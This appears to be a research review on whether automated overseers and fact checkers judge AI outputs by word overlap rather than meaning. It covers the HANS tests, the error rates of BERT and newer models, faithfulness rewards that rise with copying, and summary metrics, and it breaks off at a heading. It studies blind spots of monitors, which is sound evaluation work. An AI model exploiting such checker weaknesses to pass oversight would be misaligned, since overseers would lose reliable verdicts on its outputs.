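# Do automated overseers that rely on word overlap fail as model outputs drift from their sources?

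## What does an automated overseer check, and how do outputs drift from their sources?

An automated overseer is a system whose verdict on an AI model's output determines whether people accept, reject, score or train on it. Many overseers only check whether the output follows from a source, such as a news article, a set of search results or the log of a program's actions. Companies and researchers rely on them because language models write far more text than people can check against its sources. This reliance is greatest in scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves. An old worry is that these overseers judge by shared words rather than meaning. If so, they should do fairly well when models copy and fail predictably when models rephrase, condense and reason.

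The checker is the component that compares a claim with a source and returns a verdict. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) write it as a function A(d, c) → {0, 1}, where d is the document, c is the claim, and 1 means that d supports everything in c. The checker usually computes a score, which is then converted into a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, uses a cut-off of 0.5. Before checking, long outputs need to be divided into claims, often one per sentence, and a source too long for the checker needs to be split or searched.

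Take a source of one sentence: "The council approved the budget by seven votes to two after Mayor Ortiz withdrew her objection." A model might write any of these claims from it:

- The copy: "The council approved the budget by seven votes to two."
- The role swap: "Mayor Ortiz approved the budget after the council withdrew its objection."
- The margin of five: "Councillors passed the spending plan by a margin of five."
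- The margin of three: "Councillors passed the spending plan by a margin of three."

A claim is supported if all of its content follows from the source; papers also call such a claim faithful, grounded, attributable or consistent. The source supports the copy and the margin of five, since seven minus two is five. It contradicts the role swap and the margin of three. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that this kind of check does not guarantee that the source is right. The copy would still be supported if the real vote had been eight to one.

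### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of automated checkers. Vectara, which sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, runs one in which each language model summarises the same articles, more than 7,700 in the newer edition. A trained checker scores every summary between 0 and 1, and any summary scoring under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", so a model that wrote the margin of five would break that instruction even if its arithmetic was right.

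Checkers also verify citations. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a cited claim counts as supported if an entailment model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 that the cited source entails it. A second checker rescored 9,226 of those claims. The two checkers found almost the same overall rate of support, 51.2% and 52.1%, but disagreed on one claim in four.

An overseer's verdicts have the most far-reaching effect in training, where they shape the policy, the model under oversight. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a project on medical reasoning, uses entailment scores twice. It keeps a teacher model's worked examples only if the answer is correct and the average entailment score clears a threshold. Then, in reinforcement learning, it rewards the policy for a correct answer only if the stated evidence passes the checker. Rewards for faithfulness have a drawback, according to *Copying Is Not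 Grounding* (2026), because they rise with every sentence that a policy copies instead of writing itself.

### How checkers reach a score

One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of detecting entailment, and an NLI model returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, so they are not well suited to whole articles. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), an NLI model given a full document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, even though the document did not support the summary's last sentence.

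Their remedy is to score every summary sentence against every source sentence and arrange the scores in a grid. The simpler version of their method takes each summary sentence's highest score and averages these across the summary. In the example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67. Removing the unsupported sentence raises the average to 0.985. The low score in the grid makes the unsupported sentence easy to identify, but averaging partly hides it. The method also assumes that one source sentence is enough to support each summary sentence, so a summary sentence that combines information from two may score low against both.

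Question-answering metrics compare a summary with its source indirectly. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) generate about twenty questions from a summary, have a second model answer each one from the summary and again from the source, and compare the answers. One summary of a rugby match said Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season, but when the model was asked who had done so, its answer from the article was "Joel Moon".

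On the budget vote, the question "Who approved the budget?" should expose the role swap, since the claim gives "Mayor Ortiz" and the source gives "the council". The method does worse on the margin of five, because Wang and colleagues' answering model can only copy a span from the text, and no span of the source contains "five". The nearest is "seven votes to two", which scores zero on token-level F1, the measure of shared words they use to compare answers. The method was built to avoid relying on word overlap, but its last step still depends on it. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that question-answering and entailment metrics pick up partly different signals and that combining them works better than using either alone. Entailment is faster. Laban and colleagues measured about 430 documents a minute for their method against 20 to 40 for question-answering ones, which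 matters if the checker has to score every step of a training run.

A third approach trains a classifier. Labelled errors are hard to find, so Kryściński and colleagues made their own by taking sentences from news articles and swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or adding or removing a "not". To make correct rewordings, they translated sentences into another language and back. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained language model to tell the two groups apart. Every training claim therefore began as a single sentence from the source. This suited the summarisers of 2019, but it gave the classifier few examples of condensed text and none of conclusions drawn from several sentences.

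*MiniCheck* addressed that gap. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when taken together, and then a document containing both. Omitting one of the two sentences produced a document that no longer supports the claim. The same claim therefore appears with both labels, so the label can't be predicted from the claim's wording alone. The resulting model came within a point of GPT-4 on a benchmark of human-labelled claims, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Trained checkers have since grown larger. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 8 billion parameters that explains its verdicts and outperformed GPT-5.2 across twelve tasks.

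The last kind, the judge, needs no special training. It is a general language model given a prompt that contains the source, the claim and instructions for deciding. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from Vectara, also gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have already labelled. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, disqualifies responses that do not meet the user's request, then averages the scores of several judges. Without the first step, a vague response could score well. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded in a report that explains the challenges, but it doesn't help a user who asked what they were.

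A judge's instructions also define what counts as support, and these definitions differ. Under the prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge may accept a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and must reject it when in doubt. *RankJudge* (2026) counts paraphrases and reasonable inferences as grounded, even if they combine several statements. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a passage, likewise counts a conclusion as grounded if a reader could derive it from the passage alone. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses four grades instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so an answer with a sound main conclusion and one invented detail is graded as partially supported.

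Most people would say the margin of five is trivially entailed, but a judge instructed to reject when in doubt might reject it and still be following its instructions. A rejected inference is evidence of a weak checker only if the checker's instructions allow inferences.

### Measuring overlap

Overlap is the degree to which an output reuses the words or phrases of its source. The usual measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, who wanted to tell extractive summaries, built mostly by copying, from abstractive ones, built mostly by restating the source in new words. Their procedure moves through the summary from left to right and at each point marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that fall inside such runs:

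coverage = (sum of the lengths of the runs) / (number of words in the summary)

Density uses the squares of the lengths, so that one long run counts for more than several short ones:

density = (sum of the squared lengths of the runs) / (number of words in the summary)

If a ten-word summary copies one run of three words and another of four, its coverage is (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. Godbole and Jia use a third measure, ROUGE-2 precision, which is the share of the claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source.

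Now suppose that a checker did nothing except compute coverage and accept any claim at 0.5 or above. Ignoring capitals, and treating "councillors" and "council" as different words, the budget claims come out like this:

| Claim | Supported? | Coverage | Density | ROUGE-2 precision | Verdict of the coverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | Yes | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10.0 | 9/9 = 1.00 | Accept (right) |
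| The role swap | No | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1.8 | 4/10 = 0.40 | Accept (wrong) |
| The margin of five | Yes | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.2 | 0/9 = 0.00 | Reject (wrong) |
| The margin of three | No | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.2 | 0/9 = 0.00 | Reject (right) |

The rule fails on the role swap and on the margin of five. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because the two margin claims have identical scores on every measure. A rule based on word pairs would happen to catch this role swap, but it could easily miss other errors. For example, "Mayor Ortiz withdrew her objection after the council approved the budget by seven votes to two" reverses the order of events but uses exactly the source's sixteen words, and 13 of its 15 word pairs occur in the source.

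### Three kinds of drift

Outputs drift when their wording moves away from the source's. Paraphrase puts the same content into other words, as when "approved the budget" becomes "passed the spending plan". Compression leaves content out or combines several statements into one; Grusky and colleagues measure it as the number of words in the source divided by the number in the summary. Inference states something that the source only implies. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) includes an example in which the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F and the claim gives it as 100C. A checker can't verify that claim by matching words, because it has to convert the units.

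These changes tend to occur together in real outputs, and the "margin of five" example combines paraphrase with inference. They can also occur separately. "The council approved the budget" compresses sixteen words to five and keeps a coverage of 1.00. "The council approved the budget by five votes" requires the same subtraction as the "margin of five" example, but its coverage is 7/8. A checker that rejects the "margin of five" example may have failed because of the vocabulary or the subtraction, and that verdict alone is not enough to tell which.

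Benchmarks cover the kinds of drift unevenly. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* found that most of the items it examined required only extracting evidence directly. The instructions for writing prompts in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), including those for its grounding test, steered writers away from tasks that require mathematical or logical reasoning. Good scores on these benchmarks therefore mostly reflect performance on paraphrase and compression.

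### Two errors and one question

The coverage rule misses an error when it accepts the role swap, which is unsupported, and raises a false alarm when it rejects the margin of five, which is supported. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The coverage rule gets one of two right in each group, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

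Accuracy is a misleading measure of a judge because most outputs are grounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested candidate judges on 320 responses with human ratings, about 79% of them grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older of two prompts had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but its published accuracy and recall imply that it rejected only about 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses, for a balanced accuracy near 57%. GPT-5 with the newer prompt had an accuracy of 71.6%, but it rejected about 46 of the 68, and its balanced accuracy works out to roughly 70%.

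Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but make different errors, because the metric averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. On a dataset of expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while a small open checker with the same balanced accuracy had nearly the reverse rates. If those rates held for medical summaries, GPT-4 Turbo would miss more unsupported claims and the small checker would reject more supported ones.

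Researchers can test whether a checker uses overlap as a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar data without being what makes it right. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) give a formal criterion in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. In ordinary data, the cue, the metric and human judgment all correlate, and copied summaries are more often faithful. In test data built so that the cue no longer correlates with human judgment, a metric that depends on the cue still correlates with the cue but no longer with human judgment. The four budget claims are a tiny test set of this kind, because coverage doesn't predict which of them are supported.

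For any checker, we need to know whether it uses overlap as a shortcut and whether its errors change as outputs drift. A checker that relied only on overlap should miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms as outputs move away from the source's wording, so it would become too strict rather than too lenient. Finding that pattern in ordinary outputs wouldn't prove that the checker uses overlap, since heavily reworded claims often demand more reasoning and might cause errors even in a checker that ignores overlap. Separating the two explanations takes claims that keep the source's words but change the meaning. HANS, a diagnostic test for entailment models, includes many such claims.

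## Do entailment models decide by counting shared words?

Entailment models from around 2019 came close to counting shared words when every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. In that case they almost always predicted entailment, even when the hypothesis reversed who had done what to whom. When the two sentences shared fewer words, the models mostly erred by rejecting pairs that were entailed, and a count of shared words describes their behavior less well. An overseer treats the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, so it misses an error when it accepts a non-entailed pair and raises a false alarm when it rejects an entailed one.

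### The HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed three heuristics that a model might learn instead of entailment. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect models that use these heuristics.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
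| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. All three hypotheses in the table have a coverage of 1.00, so the coverage rule from the budget example would accept them all.

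McCoy and colleagues generated the test, HANS, from templates. One template pairs a premise of the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it doesn't. With 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. A model that followed the heuristics would label every pair as entailed and so get only the entailed half right.

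Templates also make it possible to control which words appear. Any of the nouns could plausibly do any of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student. The verbs are also familiar, since each one appears at least 50 times, in every sentence pattern the test needs, in the training set of MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs that crowdworkers helped to write.

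The researchers trained four models on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that processes words in sequence, one that uses a parse tree, and BERT, a pre-trained language model that was then among the best at this task. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, and the others scored between 67% and 77%. On the entailed half of HANS, every model got at least 93% right for every heuristic. On the non-entailed half, the other three models got between 1% and 11% right, while BERT got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents.

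BERT's few successes were uneven. It got 39% right on pairs that rearrange a list, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 0% on simple swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" with "The lawyer called the judge". Earlier work had found that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the information to tell the swapped sentences apart, but training on MNLI hadn't taught it to use that information for entailment.

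Results also vary a lot between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compares BERT models that differ only in the randomness of fine-tuning. Their MNLI scores were similar, but their accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, and on simple swaps from 0% to 66%. Someone choosing a checker by its score on an ordinary test set could not tell how well it would handle such pairs.

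### Why models learn the shortcut

The heuristics work well on MNLI. In its training set, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 2,158 pairs labeled entailment and only 261 pairs with another label. A model that always predicted entailment for these pairs would be right 89% of the time. The narrower heuristics are more accurate. The subsequence heuristic is right in 1,274 cases and wrong in 72, and the constituent heuristic is right in 1,004 and wrong in 58.

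A model can handle about half of the 261 exceptions without giving up the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the model only needs to add a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 pairs, out of about 393,000, that the rule doesn't cover, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

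Two experiments suggest that the training data is largely responsible for models' reliance on word overlap. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI and retrained BERT, it got almost everything on HANS right, so the model was able to do the task. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) instead strengthened the link between overlap and entailment. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 on pairs in which full overlap always meant entailment and anything less never did. Its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero.

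Removing the overlap cue from the training data isn't enough to produce a good model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed MNLI's high-overlap entailed pairs, along with contradictions that contained a negation. A model trained in the standard way on the remaining data scored 54.3% on HANS, barely above chance. It also scored only 58.9% on MNLI, so it was poor at entailment in general, and its overall HANS score doesn't show whether it still labeled too many pairs as entailed.

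Newer datasets also contain this cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of a rule that uses only word overlap. The rule guesses entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on a subset filtered to be hard.

### What happens below full overlap

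HANS can't show how models handle rewording, because every hypothesis in it uses only words from its premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the full range of overlap, which they defined as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. This measure is close to coverage. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training, on MNLI and tested both on SNLI, an older set of sentence pairs based on photo captions. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model labelled correctly.

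| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

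At full overlap, the HANS pattern also appears in sentences that people wrote. As overlap falls, both models reject more of the entailed pairs. Below an overlap of 0.2, BERT rejects nearly half of them, while correctly rejecting almost all of the non-entailed pairs. Rajaee and colleagues call this tendency to predict non-entailment when few words match the "reverse bias". One entailed pair with overlap below 0.2 has a premise about young people playing poker at a table and the hypothesis "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game." The debiasing methods they tried reduced the bias at full overlap but did little about the reverse bias.

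They also tested whether the overlap bias comes from pre-training or from fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, they turned HANS pairs into a fill-in-the-blank task in which BERT chose between "yes", "maybe" and "no". It got 57.5% of the entailed pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailed pairs right, which shows little preference for either answer. Then they fine-tuned it on small samples. The two figures were 73.2% and 34.4% with a sample size of 16, 98.3% and 3.3% at 32, and 100% and 0.1% at 512. Balancing the samples for overlap reduced the bias somewhat, and the figures at 512 were then 86.8% and 15.8%.

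The first half of this experiment is weak evidence. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored only 42% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, and a bias is hard to detect in a model that can hardly do the task. The second half is more convincing. With samples of 512, BERT still scored only 61.4% on MNLI but already accepted nearly every HANS pair, so it had learned the shortcut well before it was any good at entailment. However, HANS contains only full-overlap pairs, so these results can't explain where the reverse bias comes from.

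### What the error rates mean for 1,000 claims

Suppose a checker had BERT's error rates and received 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported. Then:

missed errors = 100 × (1 − accuracy on non-entailed pairs)

false alarms = 900 × (1 − accuracy on entailed pairs)

| Overlap of all 1,000 claims | Missed errors | False alarms | Unsupported share of accepted claims | Share of rejections that are right |
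|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 87 | 3 | 8.8% | 83% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 17 | 64 | 2.0% | 57% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 3 | 400 | 0.7% | 19% |

At full overlap, the check barely reduces the share of unsupported claims, from one in ten of all claims to almost one in eleven of those it accepts. Below 0.2 overlap, accepted claims are very reliable, but the checker rejects about 500 claims, four out of five of them wrongly. If a company sent rejected claims to human reviewers, they would have to read half of the output, and most of the claims they read would be supported.

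This calculation illustrates the mechanism and doesn't measure any deployed overseer. BERT is an old model, photo captions are much simpler than reports or logs, and real outputs mix claims with different levels of overlap. The calculation also assumes that 90% of claims are supported. If fewer were, the overseer would miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

An obvious response to 400 false alarms is to lower the checker's cut-off score. Rajaee and colleagues report accuracies but not the underlying scores, so working out the effect takes another assumption, which is that the scores of supported and unsupported claims with overlap below 0.2 form two bell curves of equal width. BERT accepts 55.5% of the supported claims, which puts its cut-off 0.14 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. It rejects 96.7% of the unsupported ones, which puts the cut-off 1.84 standard deviations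 above the centre of theirs. The two centres are therefore 1.98 standard deviations apart, and moving the cut-off doesn't change that distance.

| Cut-off | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own | 400 | 3 |
| Looser | 64 | 31 |
| Looser still | 3 | 78 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 |

Reducing false alarms to 3 means missing 78 of the 100 unsupported claims, nearly as many as at full overlap. Even the middle setting is worse than BERT's result between 0.8 and 1.0, where it raises 64 false alarms and misses 17 errors. If the checker uses one cut-off for all claims, loosening it for reworded claims also lets through more errors in copied ones.

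### Shared words or harder sentences?

Difficulty, the rival explanation for errors on reworded claims, could also explain the reverse bias. Accepting the poker example requires knowing that poker is a card game and that a table has a flat surface, while accepting a copied sentence requires no such knowledge. But non-entailed pairs with low overlap are often very easy. In one SNLI example, the premise is about a woman sitting in a tree with a white bird, and the hypothesis is about a woman making breakfast for her husband.

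Two details in Rajaee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. RoBERTa accepts 13 points more of the entailed pairs with overlap below 0.2 than BERT does, yet it rejects almost as many of the non-entailed ones. A looser threshold alone would have made it wrongly accept more non-entailed pairs than it did, so RoBERTa must be better at telling the pairs apart. Both models also accept more entailed pairs when there is no overlap than when there is a little, which is the opposite of what a pure word-counting rule would do. Some of the pairs with no overlap are short and general, such as "A couple sits in the grass" with "People are outside", and these may just be easier.

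*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that newer language models also tend to be less accurate on inference pairs with lower overlap and longer sentences. It measures overlap by Levenshtein distance, the number of single edits needed to turn one text into another. Longer sentences allow more edits, so this measure can't fully separate the effect of overlap from that of length.

A better way to separate a cue's effect from a pair's difficulty is to remove the cue and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* for ten surface cues they had found in MNLI, three of which were forms of lexical overlap. GPT-4o edited each pair to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, a program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation was unchanged. They counted a cue as used by the classifier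 only if removing it reliably lowered the probability of the associated label. All three overlap cues met this standard in both BERT and RoBERTa. A cue involving pairs of words like "always" and "never" did not meet it in either model, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data.

This is good evidence that overlap itself affects the predictions, but it doesn't show by how much. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 edited pairs kept their correct label. However, replacing shared words introduces new ones, which may be harder. Ravuru and Srivastava also removed cues together when several occurred in the same pair, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

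Another concern is that HANS is artificial. Some of its sentences are grammatical but hard even for people, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which most readers stumble over. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested people on a sample. Crowdworkers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), whereas nearly all of the models' errors were on non-entailed pairs, an imbalance that general difficulty can't explain. The full-overlap row from SNLI also helps address the concern about artificiality, since its sentences weren't generated from templates. However, Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in its rarer groups, so some of BERT's apparent failures there may be labeling mistakes.

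The bias towards entailment is also confined to a narrow range of overlap. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 13.3% at full overlap but 83.0% in the 0.8 to 1.0 group. The number of shared words hardly changes between the two, so a model that only counted them shouldn't behave so differently. BERT more likely checks for a word in the hypothesis that has no match in the premise, and predicts entailment if it finds none.

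That reading also makes the 83.0% less reassuring. A typical non-entailed pair in that group replaces a word, for example by turning two men in wheelchairs into two women in wheelchairs. A model can spot the error from the new word without working out who did what. BERT's accuracy on such replacements doesn't show whether it would catch a claim that rearranges its source and adds one harmless word. The role swap in the budget example is such a claim, because the only word it adds, "its", reveals nothing about the swap.

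### How later models do

Models have improved on HANS since 2019, but unevenly. An overall score of 50% is what a model gets by accepting everything.

| Model | Set-up | MNLI | HANS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 84 | 52 | Min and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 87 | 73 | Rajaee and colleagues |
| DeBERTa-v3, extra small | Distilled | 82 | 52 | Kannangara and Dutta |
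| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Distilled | 82 | 52 | Kannangara and Dutta |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuned on 128 examples | 87 | 62 | Boglioni and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Baseline labelled "Prompt" | 92 | 71 | *Task-Level Natural Language Priors* |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, no examples | 91 | 82 | Min and colleagues |

The scores in the MNLI column are only roughly comparable, because some studies use two labels and others three. GPT-4o has the best HANS score in the table, 82%, reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not change this score. The paper's fine-tuned BERT predicted entailment for about 95% of HANS pairs, much as BERT did in 2019.

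Small models matter most for oversight, because checkers that run on every output have to use little compute. They are often made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, found that two small models distilled in the standard way scored about 82% on MNLI but only about 52% on HANS. The HANS scores rose to 68% and 66% with 50,000 examples and a method that adds reworded training examples and gives more weight to those on which the larger model is consistent.

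Model size helps, but not reliably. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on 128 examples. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 61.5% on HANS after training on MNLI and 66.7% after training on SNLI. The 13-billion version did worse than the 7-billion one with both training sets.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 scores 98.9% on the entailed half of HANS and 42.3% on the non-entailed half. That is far better than BERT in 2019, but the model still accepts more than half of the HANS pairs it should reject, despite scoring 91.7% on MNLI.

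*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the results of several prompted models by heuristic. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 accepted about 96% of entailed pairs. It rejected all of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80% of the constituent pairs. It therefore handled rearranged sentences correctly but made errors when the hypothesis was a continuous piece of the premise. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model behaved more like BERT and rejected only 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Mistral 7B, by contrast, rejected most of the non-entailed pairs but accepted only about half of the entailed ones, even though these reused the premise's words.

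Prompting could greatly change how often a model rejected non-entailed pairs. With no examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rejected between 35% and 54% of them, depending on the heuristic. With three examples from MNLI in its prompt, it rejected less than 4%. This resembles what Rajaee and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned BERT on a few pairs.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that asking models to reason step by step reduces their reliance on shortcuts. The results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 support a weaker conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 6.0% to 56.8%, but lowered its accuracy on entailed ones from 99.7% to 52.5%, so balanced accuracy rose only from about 53% to 55%. The main effect was that the model missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, as it would have with a stricter threshold. GPT-4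 kept its high accuracy on entailed pairs when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 80% to 94% for constituent pairs but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% for subsequence pairs.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its 82% may understate what judges can do now. But high scores on the standard datasets wouldn't show that the problem is gone. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight language models and several fine-tuned ones on pairs with the nouns removed, which takes away most of the meaning. Every system that answered directly still kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. On ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool entailment models, the systems kept only 14% to 29%. All eight language models also held up better on newly written items in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues, so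 memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation. The study doesn't show whether word overlap is one of those cues, or whether models that reason before answering are less affected.

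## Do summary-checking metrics measure faithfulness or copying?

HANS and SNLI test entailment models on pairs of short sentences. Model-written news summaries are closer to what an overseer sees, and people have labeled their errors. On this data, trained metrics from around 2020 correlated more strongly with how much a summary copied its source than with human judgments of faithfulness. It is less certain that these metrics fail when summaries stop copying, because the best-known evidence comes from about eight summarizers.

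### Why copying predicted faithfulness

Overlap helped indicate faithfulness because the summarizers of the time made fewer errors when they copied. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked crowdworkers whether sentences from five summarizers were faithful to their articles. Each summarizer was trained on CNN/DM, XSum or both. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with bullet-point highlights, and models trained on it mostly copy. XSum pairs BBC articles with their one-sentence introductions, and models trained on it mostly rephrase. The last column gives the average share of crowdworkers who called a sentence faithful.

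| Training data | Summarizer | Three-word sequences not in the source (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Pointer-generator | 13 | 70 |
| CNN/DM | BertSum | 39 | 95 |
| CNN/DM | Bottom-Up | 42 | 64 |
| CNN/DM | Fast-abs-rl | 50 | 68 |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97 | 40 |
| XSum | BertSum | 98 | 61 |
| XSum | TConv | 99 | 39 |

The pointer-generator and BertSum were both about 30 points less faithful when trained on XSum than on CNN/DM. Within CNN/DM, the link between copying and faithfulness is hard to see, since BertSum copied less than the pointer-generator and was far more faithful. But the crowdworkers weren't shown sentences copied exactly from all or part of a source sentence, which made up about 70% of the pointer-generator's CNN/DM output. If all of those were faithful, its overall faithfulness rate would be about 91%.

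Comparing the two datasets changes the training data as well as the amount of copying. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated the two by making the same trained model copy more or less. Whenever the model, BART, copied a run of n words, they multiplied the probability of that summary by

2^(−n²/h²)

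where a smaller h discourages copying more strongly. With h = 4, one copied run of ten words multiplies the probability by about 0.013, while two runs of five words multiply it by 0.11. The model therefore breaks up long copied passages first.

Crowdworkers then judged 600 summaries at each setting. For BART trained on CNN/DM, they judged 91% factual with no penalty, 87% with h = 4 and 77% with h = 2. For BART trained on XSum, they judged 45% factual with no penalty, 41% with h = 2 and 54% with a strong reward for copying. So even within a single model, copying less led to more errors.

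The training data mattered more. Dreyer and colleagues estimated how factual each model would be at the same level of abstractiveness, halfway along their scale, and got 84% for the CNN/DM model and 57% for the XSum model. Mismatches between training summaries and their articles may explain the gap. When the researchers shortened the articles in a third dataset but left the reference summaries unchanged, the model became less factual, probably because it had learned to write things that its source didn't contain. Some of the link between copying and faithfulness may therefore reflect how well the training summaries matched their articles.

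Word overlap also stopped working as a cue on XSum, where summaries copy little. Durmus, He and Diab found that the overlap between a sentence and its source had no significant correlation with human judgments there, compared with a correlation of 0.12 to 0.16 on CNN/DM. Their question-answering metric reached 0.26 on XSum and 0.32 on CNN/DM. An entailment model did no better than word overlap on either dataset, and they suggest that it accepted unfaithful sentences that shared many words with the article.

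### How closely the metrics follow copying

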